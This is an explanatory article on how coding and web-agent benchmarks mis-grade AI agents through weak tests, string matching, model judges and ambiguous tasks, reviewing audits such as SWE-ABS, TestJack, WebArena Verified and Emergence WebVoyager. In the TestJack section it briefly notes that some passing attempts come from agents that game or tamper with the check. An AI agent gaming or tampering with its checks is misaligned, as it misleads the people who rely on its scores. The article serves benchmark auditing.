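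A patch that behaves differently from the reference can still be correct, because the reference includes choices that the issue left open. Wang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of 77 of the 260 patches against their issues. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issues were too vague about the behaviour on which the patch and the reference differed.

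Half of the 22 incorrect patches, like the SymPy one, fixed the reported bug but broke something unrelated. Six fixed only part of the reported bug. For example, a scikit-learn function crashed when the user gave a setting as a fraction between 0 and 1, and after the patch it still crashed for some fractions. Three made unnecessary, harmful changes, and two contained plain coding errors.

A task from the plotting library matplotlib is typical of the undecided patches. According to the issue, certain figures can't be saved in Python's own storage format because part of the figure, the canvas, can't be stored. The agent's patch leaves out the canvas when saving, so the figure has no canvas when it is loaded again. With the reference patch, the canvas is still accessible after loading. The only request in the issue is that saving should work, so a reader can't tell whether the agent failed.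 The proportion of such cases suggests that many task statements don't settle which patches are correct.

Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the sample to all 877 passing patches. If 22 in every 77 suspicious patches are wrong, that makes about 74, and another 23 failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff had not flagged them. The total is about 97, or 11% of the passing patches. Since the three agents passed 58.5% of the tasks on average, their resolve rates would be about 6.4 points too high. The paper's abstract gives 6.2 points, and still does on the programme page of ICSE 2026, the software engineering conference where the paper appeared, but the counts in the body of the paper support 6.4. Both figures treat every undecided patch as correct and rest on the judgement of one researcher, who consulted a second in doubtful cases.

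### Writing stronger tests in advance

With PatchDiff, someone has to read each suspicious patch. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published SWE-ABS, a system that adds new tests to each task that are meant to run on any patch without a person involved. GPT-5 writes most of these tests.

The first stage deals with code that the tests don't reach. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes further tests with unusual inputs. It then reviews its own tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, an analysis program traces which lines in the same function or class influence the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 gets a list of any such lines that the tests don't run, and writes tests that run them.

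In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two "mutants" for each task, which are nearly correct solutions with a deliberate error, meant to pass the tests. Three language-model judges vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If an incorrect mutant passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If the tests reject a mutant that is equivalent to the reference, GPT-5 loosens them. Yu and colleagues found that the judges' votes matched human labels on 98 of 100 mutants.

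One mutant concerns Astropy, an astronomy library. The issue requires Astropy to ignore case when reading a certain file format, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it, so any mixture of cases works. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The original tests used only the two accepted spellings, so the mutant passed. One extra input, such as "No", is enough to catch it, and the new test is fair because the issue states that the format ignores case.

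Yu and colleagues ran the new SWE-ABS tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The score of the top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. UTBoost, an earlier tool that two of the same researchers helped to write, also has a language model write extra tests. It rejected 105 of the same patches, across 10 tasks, and lowered the average score by 0.70 percentage points, compared with 14.56 for SWE-ABS.

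Most of that drop came from GPT-5's first batch of tests, which lowered the average score by 10.34 points before any analysis of unreached lines or any mutants. The coverage work then lowered it by about one more point, and the mutants by a little over three. Yu and colleagues count a task as "strengthened" if any patch that used to pass now fails, even if the new test is wrong. The comparison of 251 tasks with 10 therefore shows that SWE-ABS is much stricter than UTBoost, but not how much of that strictness is justified.

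The ranking changed as well. TRAE dropped from first place to fifth, and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved from second to first. All 30 agents changed position, but they had started within 8.4 points of each other, with several tied, so small changes in score could reorder them. Under UTBoost, 24 of them changed position although the average score barely moved. A better measure is the rank correlation between the old and new orders, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two are unrelated. It was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for SWE-ABS. The new order is an improvement only if mistakes in the new tests affect all agents about equally. They might not, because GPT-5 was given the reference patch when it wrote the tests, and a mistaken test is likely to favour agents whose patches resemble the reference.

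### When the new tests are wrong

Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that in 53, the new tests required something specific to the reference patch. In one task, the test-running tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary values. The reference patch displays them through a function that shortens long values, with the limit set to 42 characters instead of the usual 240. The issue doesn't mention a limit, but GPT-5 wrote one test that fails if the output is longer than 42 characters and another that looks for a memory address in the output. An agent that fixed the crash but kept the usual limit would have failed.

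This is the same fault as in the tests for `get_annotation` and the scikit-learn warning, and GPT-5 produced it despite instructions to avoid such tests and a separate step for finding them. Its loosened tests can also be questionable. For an Astropy task about a misleading error message, GPT-5 first required the exact message, then only the words "expected", "found" and "first column" and the two column names. That test will pass an agent that keeps the old sentence pattern but may fail one that rewrites the message to say plainly which column is missing.

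The researchers corrected the 53 sets of tests by hand and included the corrected versions in the headline numbers. They also report that leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 and the average drop in score from 14.56 points to 11.22. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks whose original tests were unfair. Those rejections may still be right, but they depend on the corrections having caught every problem.

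Two of the paper's authors sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error to see what mistakes the new tests catch. The paper lists 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes, and puts the rest in smaller groups. The slides that Yu and colleagues prepared for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 give 46 and 29. More importantly, neither list has a category for correct patches, so the exercise doesn't estimate how often the tests reject good work.

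Some of the rejections are clearly correct. In one Django task, according to the issue, the "Save as new" button should appear to users who have permission to add records, because saving a copy creates a new record. The old code checked for permission to change records. One agent's patch requires both permissions, so a user who can add records but not change them still doesn't see the button. The issue describes this case, but the original tests didn't cover it.

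Yu and colleagues' opening example is harder to judge. The change requested in django-10973, as they summarise it, is for Django to start PostgreSQL's command-line program with the standard Python function `subprocess.run` and pass the database password in an environment variable, a named value that one program hands to another. Environment variables have to be text, so the reference patch uses `str(passwd)` to convert the password. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Of the patches that passed, 25 leave out the conversion and fail the new test, which supplies a number as the password.

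It is debatable whether the issue required Django to accept a numeric password. Writing `123456` in a settings file without quotation marks is an easy mistake that a robust program would handle, and the reference patch converts the password to text. But a password is naturally text, the issue doesn't mention any other kind, and an error message is a reasonable response to a setting of the wrong type. If numeric passwords worked before the change, the 25 patches broke something, because a refactoring is supposed to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Yu and colleagues don't show that numeric passwords worked before. They rely on the fact that `subprocess.run` requires the value to be text, but a patch also meets that requirement as long as every user's password is text.

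Whether these 25 patches should pass is disputed, and SWE-ABS changed them from passes to fails. The paper counts them as "semantically incorrect", along with the other 2,159. Nobody has published a count of how many of those 2,159 resemble the "Save as new" button case and how many resemble the password case.

### Judging each patch against the task statement

In *TESTJACK* (October 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues try to separate false passes from underspecified tasks. Their system writes tests after it has seen an agent's patch and treats the task statement as the only authority on what the patch had to do. It uses the reference patch just to show that a new test can be passed.

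An auditing agent built on GPT-5.5 first sets up three copies of the project, one with the evaluated agent's patch, one with the reference patch and one with no patch. Any benchmark test that passes on the unpatched copy is not evidence that the fix works. The auditor then breaks the task statement into requirements and notes which ones the tests cover and whether the patch meets them. It looks for code in the patch that no test runs, and plants small errors to see which ones the tests detect. For every suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the evaluated agent's patch and pass on the reference patch. A second agent reviews each of these tests against the task statement, without using the reference patch to work out what was required, and rejects any that check for something the statement didn't request. The system refutes a patch only if the patch fails at least one test that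 survives this review.

In one task, the auditor found an incorrect patch that passes the benchmark's tests. The task requires a scripting language to support assignments that step through an array backwards, so `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the array `a`. The agent's patch copies the values one at a time within the same array. Starting from [10, 20, 30], it writes 10 into the last place, leaves 20 where it is, and then copies the last value, which is now 10, into the first place. The result is [10, 20, 10] instead of [30, 20, 10]. The patch passes because the tests only assign from a separate list, which it handles correctly.

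Another task is to let users send output to a file by writing a format name, a colon and a file path. Many agents' patches fail when the path itself contains a colon. The reference patch handles this case, but the task statement doesn't specify the expected behavior and the benchmark doesn't test it. Yao and colleagues record this as a fault in the statement and don't overturn the agents' passes. By that standard, the numeric password in django-10973 might not count against an agent either.

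Altogether they audited 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. Some passing attempts come from agents that game or tamper with the check instead of doing the work, and the auditor looks for those too. On SWE-bench Verified the share was only 7.6%, the lowest of the five. Four other estimates exist for the same benchmark:

| Method | Passing patches | Share judged incorrect |
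|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| All of the developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff with manual inspection (Wang and colleagues) | the same 877 | about 11% |
| SWE-ABS (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |
| TestJack (Yao and colleagues) | 805 from one agent | 7.6% |

UTBoost and SWE-ABS examined the same patches, so the difference between their results comes entirely from the tests. The TestJack figure is harder to compare with the others. Its patches come from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that may write fewer incorrect patches or remember some of the original fixes from training. In addition, the auditor can reject a patch only by citing a requirement in the task statement. For a benchmark whose statements are short bug reports, that rule alone could account for much of the gap with SWE-ABS.

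Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on three newer benchmarks, where their own audit had refuted only 50.4% of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected. The other rejections are not necessarily wrong, because the audit gets only three attempts at writing a test for each patch and can miss real errors. Their cheaper variant, which audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, agreed with the full audit in 49.2% of its rejections. They attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified task statements. A test that seems fair for the patch that prompted it can be unfair to another patch based on a different reading of the statement. The low agreement is better evidence that language models often differ on what a statement requires than that either system is right.

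The newer benchmarks did no better than the old ones. DeepSWE consists of 113 tasks written from scratch, with tests written by hand, and TestJack refuted 43.5% of the passes on it. On SWE-Marathon it refuted 15 of 28, though from only two tasks. In July, OpenAI asked for benchmarks that developers write specifically to test models. Tests written for that purpose should be less likely to depend on one patch's function names, but these results suggest that they are still incomplete. Long tasks contain more requirements, and the writer has to think of a test for each one and for the cases in which it might go wrong.

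### What SWE-Bench Pro's tests leave out

TestJack refuted 29.2% of passing attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, almost four times the share on SWE-bench Verified with the same model and agent program. In a sample of 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, SWE-ABS overturned a pass in 97, and scores fell by 16.46 points on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that a hard benchmark doesn't necessarily have strong tests. Agents at the time passed far fewer tasks on Pro than on Verified, but a similar share of their passes failed the new tests.

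An earlier audit, published one day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, used Anthropic's model Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark. It also found lenient tests. Leniency was the most common fault, and in many tasks the tests barely checked the requested feature. OpenAI's July audit listed low coverage as the main fault in a much smaller share of the benchmark, but it assigned each task only one main fault.

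One of the lenient tasks comes from NodeBB, a program for running discussion forums. The task statement requires that people be able to register with an invitation alone, without giving an email address, but both hidden tests still supply one. The developers seem to have edited the tests only to fit a function whose inputs had changed. Such a test looks like a proper fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code, which doesn't accept the new inputs, and passes on the new code. But it only checks that the agent changed the function's inputs, so an agent could pass while still making the email address compulsory.

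The tests can even require the wrong answer. Flipt, a program that switches software features on and off, has an operator meaning "is not one of". When the developers added it, they accidentally made it behave like "is one of" and wrote tests to match. They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark uses the earlier version. One of its tests checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false" when the correct answer is "true". An agent that makes the same mistake gets a false pass, and an agent that implements the operator correctly gets a false fail.

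The same audit found that the requirement lists Deng and colleagues added to the statements often included items that the tests don't check. The list for a task from the email program Tutanota, for example, specifies untested implementation details. The lists help to prevent false fails, but an agent can ignore any requirement that no test enforces and still pass. This may partly explain why TestJack, which checks a patch against every line of the statement, refutes so many more passes on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the refuted patches would probably satisfy a user who had never seen the list.

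SWE-Bench+, a 2024 study, manually reviewed one agent's successes on the original SWE-bench and removed those that passed because the tests were weak or the issue gave away the solution. The agent's resolve rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, according to Yao and colleagues. This is a much larger relative drop than any of the later studies found, but it combines the effects of both faults, and it comes from an unscreened version of the benchmark and an agent that solved few tasks.

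### Asking the maintainers

All of these studies compare patches with an issue or a reference patch. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR took a more direct approach and asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if they were ordinary submissions. The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes and gave their main reason, which could be that the feature didn't work, the patch broke other code, or the code quality was poor.

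The share of patches that maintainers would have merged was, on average, about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's scores. This gap isn't a rate of false passes, because a maintainer can reject a patch that works perfectly if it is badly organised or doesn't follow the project's conventions, and issues rarely mention either. Maintainers' judgments also vary. When METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed all its results relative to that 68%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

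## Web tasks graded by comparing answers

A software test can run a patch and check what the code does. A web agent that looks something up produces only text, so grading it means determining whether that text gives the same answer as a reference written in advance. WebArena has three ways to compare them. Exact match requires identical text, the substring check requires certain strings to appear anywhere in the answer, and the model judge compares meaning. Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept all three for *WebChoreArena*, a benchmark of harder tasks on WebArena's sites.

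*Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on H Company's web agent, reports that 176 WebArena tasks are graded by required substrings and 45 by exact match.

### How each comparison goes wrong

Suppose a user asks how many orders a customer has placed, and the reference answer is "12". An agent that replies "The customer has placed 12 orders" fails under exact match, although the reply would satisfy the user. Miyai and colleagues list this among WebArena's common faults. Some of its exact-match tasks don't clearly tell the agent to reply with only the answer.

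Exact match rarely gives a false pass, because a wrong answer would have to equal the reference, which happens mainly when the reference is wrong too. Andreux and colleagues reviewed WebArena's tasks by hand and corrected 71 of them. Some corrections only fixed spelling, but one changed the expected number of orders from 24 to 21. Before that correction, an agent that answered 21 would have failed and one that answered 24 would have passed, whatever the method of comparison.

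Substring matching tolerates extra words because it ignores the rest of the reply, but this also lets wrong answers pass. In the customer look-up described earlier, the answer must contain "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", so an agent could pass by copying the entire customer list into its reply. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a review of ten benchmarks. They add that the check ignores negation, so "The customer is not Sean Miller (sean@gmail.com)" would also pass.

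An agent that can't decide between two customers might name both, which is more likely than pasting in a whole customer list. Substring matching gives this answer full credit, even though the user would still have to find out which customer is right. It can also reject correct answers, such as "$1,200" when the reference is "1200".

A model judge can handle extra words and different wording, but it makes mistakes of its own. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard University and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, without giving a total. The judge accepted this answer. To catch the error, it would have had to add the two times, which come to 53 minutes. A simple program that searched the reply for the number 63 would have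 rejected the answer.

Model judges also reject correct answers. Miyai and colleagues found that GPT sometimes marked answers wrong over superficial differences in format, in tasks whose instructions didn't specify one. Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using a judge without validating it, but in an appendix table they credit WebArena's makers with measuring the judge's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the lenient comparisons overstate agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%.

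Andreux and colleagues replaced all the string comparisons with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, to catch false passes under substring matching and to stop rejecting harmless variations under exact match. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. But the judges are all the same model, so their errors aren't independent. If GPT-4.1 tends not to add 45 and 8, most of the five will probably make that mistake.

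With this panel, H Company's agent passed 67.4% of WebArena's tasks using the original labels and 69.6% using the corrected ones. The company doesn't give a score under WebArena's own comparisons, so readers can't tell how much the panel itself changed the result. It also benefits if its judges are lenient, because it is grading its own agent.

A judge could instead look at the whole attempt. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that judged attempts from the instruction, the agent's actions and the last screenshot. Their verdicts agreed with WebArena's checks on 68.0% to 82.1% of tasks, depending on the model. The agent passed only about 15% of the tasks, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with the checks about 85% of the time. Some of the disagreements may also have been errors in the checks,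 which the researchers treated as correct. Newer models may do better.

### Instructions that leave the answer open

All three comparisons work better when the instruction makes clear what kind of answer the user wants. Exact match would be fair for the question about the number of orders if the question ended with "reply with the number only", because a full sentence would then not be allowed. Miyai and colleagues did this in their own benchmark, where exact-match tasks include a sentence such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words."

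It's harder to repair an instruction whose scope is unclear. One WebArena task reads "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023". A shop's records might include orders that the customer has paid for but not received, and orders that the customer returned for a refund. The agent has to decide which of these are successful, and its decision can change the numbers. The check accepts only one set of numbers, so an agent that reads "successful" in a different but reasonable way can fail.

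Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites, which they audited and revised for *Emergence WebVoyager*. For example, when an agent is told to "search for the latest preprints about quantum computing", some graders would pass it for only running the search, while others would expect it to present a relevant paper. Another task asks the agent to "book a highly-rated hotel" near the Louvre. Akkil and colleagues say that the intention in such tasks is often just to find a suitable hotel, but an agent that takes "book" literally might go on to log in or pay. Graders may also have different thresholds for "highly-rated".

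The reference answers label some WebArena tasks as unachievable. Miyai and colleagues describe one that tells the agent to buy the highest rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that the site can't sort by rating and has too many products in that category. One agent bought a product with a 100% rating and was marked as failing. No product can be rated higher than that, so if this one met the other conditions, the agent did what the user wanted. The task was possible but more tedious than the annotators thought reasonable, and tedium doesn't stop an agent from opening hundreds of product pages.

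On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, H Company's agent completed several tasks that human evaluators had labelled infeasible. Such a label often means only that the annotators didn't find a way to do the task. One task was to change the language of the Chrome browser to Korean, although Chrome had no visible setting for it. The agent opened a terminal and changed the language with system commands. Andreux and colleagues left these tasks out of their success rate.

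Agents that do nothing can also pass tasks like these. WebArena's expected answer to impossible requests is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply as correct. An agent that gives up before opening a page can therefore get the same credit as one that searches the site and correctly concludes that the information isn't there.

### Audits of recorded failures

Miyai and colleagues began their audit of WebArena by manually reviewing the 229 tasks that three agents, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had all failed. These came from the 684 of 812 tasks that remained after they excluded the map tasks, because the map site had been malfunctioning since April 2025. About 134 of the 229 (58.5%) were faulty. Of these, 75 had annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, and 59 had errors in how the check compared answers.

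The 134 faulty tasks are 19.6% of the 684 (Miyai and colleagues write 20.0%) and 16.5% of all 812. Both shares are minimums if the reviewers judged correctly, because nobody reviewed the 128 map tasks or the 455 tasks that at least one agent had passed. Most tasks with overly lenient checks would be among those 455, since a lenient check makes it more likely that some agent passes. Miyai and colleagues conclude that WebArena scores would level off at around 80%. They had a reason to stress this limit because they were introducing a replacement, but they present the audit as a way to find the limit and don't claim it as a contribution.

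In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues examined single attempts instead of whole tasks. They sampled published recordings of attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and analysed 150 of them. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld, 24 from WorkArena, and 23 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena and AssistantBench. WorkArena consists of office tasks on ServiceNow's platform, VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images to WebArena, and AssistantBench consists of questions about the open web.

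Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every recording. They labelled each attempt a genuine failure, a false fail, a broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Their labels or causes differed on 74 of the 150 attempts. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 and 30 others on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. A majority vote settled disagreements, and for the remaining 46 attempts the researchers used the label the models shared.

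Of the 150 recorded failures, 23 (15.3%) were found to be wrong. Sixteen were false fails and seven came from broken tasks. Another five were unclear. WebArena had five false fails among its 23 attempts, or 21.7%. In one of them, the agent had correctly listed the five posts among the top ten in the books forum that recommend a single book. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for WebArena's share runs from about 10% to 42%.

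AssistantBench also had five wrong verdicts, but all came from broken tasks. In one, the agent met an error on a search engine and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts. Its checks read database fields, so the agent's wording doesn't matter. OSWorld's checks also inspect results instead of answers, but they rejected correct work in eight of 57 attempts.

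*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He et al., October 2026) is the most detailed look at this problem for a current model. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a selection from WebArena. They used four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the task's usual workflow. All four settings included a memory aid that recorded the agent's progress.

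People then reviewed every failed run, using the state of the website, the screenshots and the final answer. They could change a fail to a pass only if the agent had demonstrably done what the task required and the check had rejected it because of formatting, an overly strict text comparison or another documented limitation. They left the fail in place if the answer was incomplete or the only evidence of success was the agent's own notes.

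| GPT-5.5 setting | Passed the original check | Passed after human review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The reviewers found 47 false fails among 468 recorded failures, or about 10%. That is half the WebArena share in the July study, but the July figure comes from only 23 attempts, so the two results are consistent. The causes included correct answers in the wrong format, successful website changes that the check missed, and valid results followed by an unsuitable final action.

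The corrections also change some of the comparisons between settings. Under the original check, an agent without the guide passed six fewer tasks when it had ten extra steps, which would suggest that longer runs do harm. After review, the difference was one task. The guide made no difference at 15 steps under the original check, but added three passes after review. False fails therefore don't affect every setting equally. The gains from the guide weren't statistically significant in either comparison, so these results don't show that it works.

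Gan and colleagues didn't review the passes, so their corrected scores could only go up. The other two audits also started from recorded failures. The three audits show that WebArena rejects a fair amount of correct work, but they provide little evidence of how often it accepts wrong answers.

### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, whether or not agents had passed them. It corrected checks that didn't fit their tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, and replaced the three comparisons with a single method that uses neither substrings nor a model judge.

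ServiceNow's documentation demonstrates the method on the task about successful orders. The agent has to reply in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. One field gives the type of task, either `RETRIEVE`, `MUTATE` (change something on the site) or `NAVIGATE`. Another gives the status, either `SUCCESS` or an error code such as `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` or `PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR`. A third contains any data the agent retrieved, and a fourth explains any error.

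In the example, the agent returns five records, each with a month and a number of orders: 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5. It writes "Jan" and "Feb" but spells out "March" and "April". The evaluation program first converts each value to a standard form for its type, so "Jan" becomes "january" and 12 becomes 12.0. It does the same for dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. It then compares the whole structure with the expected one, and the agent passes.

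This would prevent the failures described above. The answer "12" has its own field, so the agent doesn't need to put it in a sentence. If an agent copied every customer into the data field, the list wouldn't match the reference. A reply of 45 and 8 minutes wouldn't match 63 either. The same answer also always gets the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed with a model judge.

The task type addresses the earlier case in which the original check passed an agent that only opened the page with the data. WebArena Verified still checks which page the agent visited, but it also requires the agent to report the task type as `RETRIEVE`. An agent that mistakes the task for navigation will report `NAVIGATE` and fail. An agent that reports `RETRIEVE` without returning the data should also fail, because the data field won't match.

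The published results are limited for an audit of this size. According to the paper's abstract, the new version reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent the team evaluated. It is unclear from the abstract whether this means 11% of the false fails or 11 percentage points of all tasks. In the first case, nearly nine in ten false fails remained, which would be a modest result. In the second, the improvement is larger than any that Gan and colleagues found by reviewing failures on WebArena-Lite. The abstract gives no figure for false passes, although ServiceNow says the new checks reduce those as well.

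The team also released a harder subset to make evaluation cheaper, but its reported size varies. The abstract describes 137 tasks, about 17% of the full 812, which is consistent with the 83% cost reduction it reports. The documentation lists 258 tasks. Anyone comparing two scores on "WebArena Verified Hard" needs to know which version each score comes from.

The abstract attributes WebArena's faults to "normal benchmark maturation", not to automatic grading itself. That is fair for most of the comparison faults, which ordinary programming can fix. It is less convincing for the ambiguous instructions, because no comparison can determine what the user meant by a successful order.

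### What a required format adds

ServiceNow justifies the JSON reply by saying that modern language models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. That is probably true, but the agent also has to choose the right values for the fields, which aren't always obvious. For example, "Show me the orders from January" could be a request to open a page or to report what is on it. An agent that picks the wrong type could fail even if the user would have been happy with either. It can also be unclear whether to report an error. If a shop doesn't list its phone number, `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` is clearly the right code. For the product under $20, an agent could reasonably report success after buying a well-rated one, or an error because the site can't sort by rating.

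An instruction can prevent these mistakes by spelling out the categories, as SWE-Bench Pro's lists of requirements do for function names. Zhu and colleagues hold that an agent that doesn't follow a format the user specified has truly failed. Failing the agent is then fair, but the score measures whether it can follow reporting rules as well as whether it can use a website.

A required format can also make a task easier by giving the agent useful information that a user who simply asks a question doesn't provide. If the instruction had required the travel time as a single number of minutes, the agent would have known to add 45 and 8. Similarly, an agent given one field for the month and another for the number of orders knows how to break down its results.

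Andreux and colleagues report that minor rewording of prompts changed their agent's accuracy by 5–10%. An agent might therefore score differently on WebArena Verified than on the original WebArena because of the format instructions alone, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

Miyai and colleagues made a smaller change. They kept WebArena's three comparisons but wrote the expected format into their instructions, and three annotators for each website checked one another's tasks. They say many ambiguities only became apparent when agents attempted the tasks, so they ran agents, studied the errors and revised the tasks several times. They spent more than 300 hours on 532 tasks. Eight students later attempted one task from each template and succeeded on 50.2%. According to the researchers, the students failed because they miscounted or overlooked instructions, not because the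 questions were faulty. The researchers acknowledge that, because the instructions are so clear, the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle the ambiguous requests that people make in practice.

### Live websites

Reference answers for WebArena's self-hosted sites stay correct, but those for live websites can soon be out of date. WebVoyager's tasks use 15 public sites, including Amazon and Booking.com, and researchers usually have people or language models judge the attempts.

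For their March 2026 revision, Akkil and colleagues had two annotators independently review all 643 tasks. More than 75 tasks had fixed dates, many of which had already passed, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Other researchers had substituted later dates, often without saying how they chose them. The choice affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. One task asked for locksmiths that are "open now", so the right answer depended on when and where somebody ran it. Many tasks also started the agent on a particular website but didn't require it to stay there. Around 15% barely needed a web agent, such as one asking for the world record in the men's 100 metres.

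Companies had also altered the benchmark before reporting their scores. The makers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues say that many were only difficult. The Browser Use team also reviewed by hand only the attempts that its automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, so a wrong pass would have stayed in the score. Skyvern changed a search for a recipe with a five-star rating to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is easier to find. Their reported scores, 89% for Browser Use and 85.8% for Skyvern, therefore come from different tasks and different grading.

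Model judges add further uncertainty. Akkil and colleagues cite research in which automatic evaluators for WebVoyager disagreed with human graders in 20–40% of cases. Andreux and colleagues report a score of 97.1% on a 590-task version of the benchmark, graded by a majority vote of three GPT-4o judges that saw only the last five screenshots. The judges may be wrong more often than the agent, so this score doesn't show that the agent has nearly mastered the tasks.

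The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script fills in dates a fixed number of days in the future. Akkil and colleagues also set rules for retries and for CAPTCHAs, which a person may solve for the agent. Two researchers, rather than an automatic check, review each attempt using written criteria for success and failure, including which variations of an answer are acceptable. They reached the same verdict 95.9% of the time.

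OpenAI's web agent, Operator, passed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Akkil and colleagues present the gap as evidence that their method is more rigorous, but they also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, required agents to use particular sites, and ran the tasks later, after the websites had changed. OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks before calculating its score. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much of the 18-point gap comes from better grading. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds a competing web agent.

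The 95.9% agreement shows only that two researchers with the same written criteria usually reach the same verdict. This is an improvement over letting each grader decide what "highly-rated" means. But the criteria are for the graders, and an agent that sees only the task still has to guess which hotels the graders will count.

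## Web tasks graded by the final state of the site

Other web tasks ask the agent to change something, such as an order, a record or a setting. The agent's reply is poor evidence that it made the change. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that confirms a special request for a hotel booking while the field for special requests is still empty. A check that read only the reply might pass this run.

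A state check reads the data a site has stored. WebArena's check of the newest forum post is a simple example. In some of the benchmarks below, agents send commands directly to an application instead of clicking through web pages. This makes little difference to the check, which reads only the stored records.

MedAgentBench, which simulates an electronic health record, has such tasks but does not check stored records. When an agent tries to enter something, the program reports success but stores nothing. The benchmark's developers documented this simplification, but *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that nothing the agent reads mentions it, and that the check uses the success message as its evidence. The score therefore shows only whether the agent sent the expected request.

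### What the check reads, compares and ignores

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe a thorough state check for 224 tasks on copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It works as follows:

1. The benchmark loads a prepared database, so every run of a task starts from the same records.
2. It copies the tables before the agent starts and again after the agent finishes.
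3. It matches rows in the two copies by their identifiers and lists every row that is new, missing or different.
4. It sets aside differences in fields that the task's author has marked as irrelevant, such as the time of the last update.
5. It compares the rest with the author's list of expected changes. Each entry gives a table, a kind of change, conditions on the values and the number of rows.

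The agent passes only if all the expected changes happened and nothing else did. Microsoft's ThinkingBox grades 507 business tasks in much the same way. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), ThinkingBox compares the final database for each task with a correct one, and flags duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

A narrow check looks up only the record that the request was about. To see the difference, take an invented help desk with three tickets:

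| Ticket | Subject | Assigned to | Last updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Refund not received | nobody | Monday 09:10 |
| 102 | Wrong address on invoice | Ana | Monday 11:45 |
| 103 | Printer jam | Carl | Tuesday 08:30 |

The user writes "Assign the refund ticket to someone in billing." Ana and Ben both work in billing, and the benchmark's reference solution assigns the ticket to Ana. The narrow check reads one field, the assignee of the refund ticket (ticket 101), and passes if it is Ana. The full check passes if all three tickets match their state after the reference solution, ignoring the "Last updated" column because it depends on when the agent ran.

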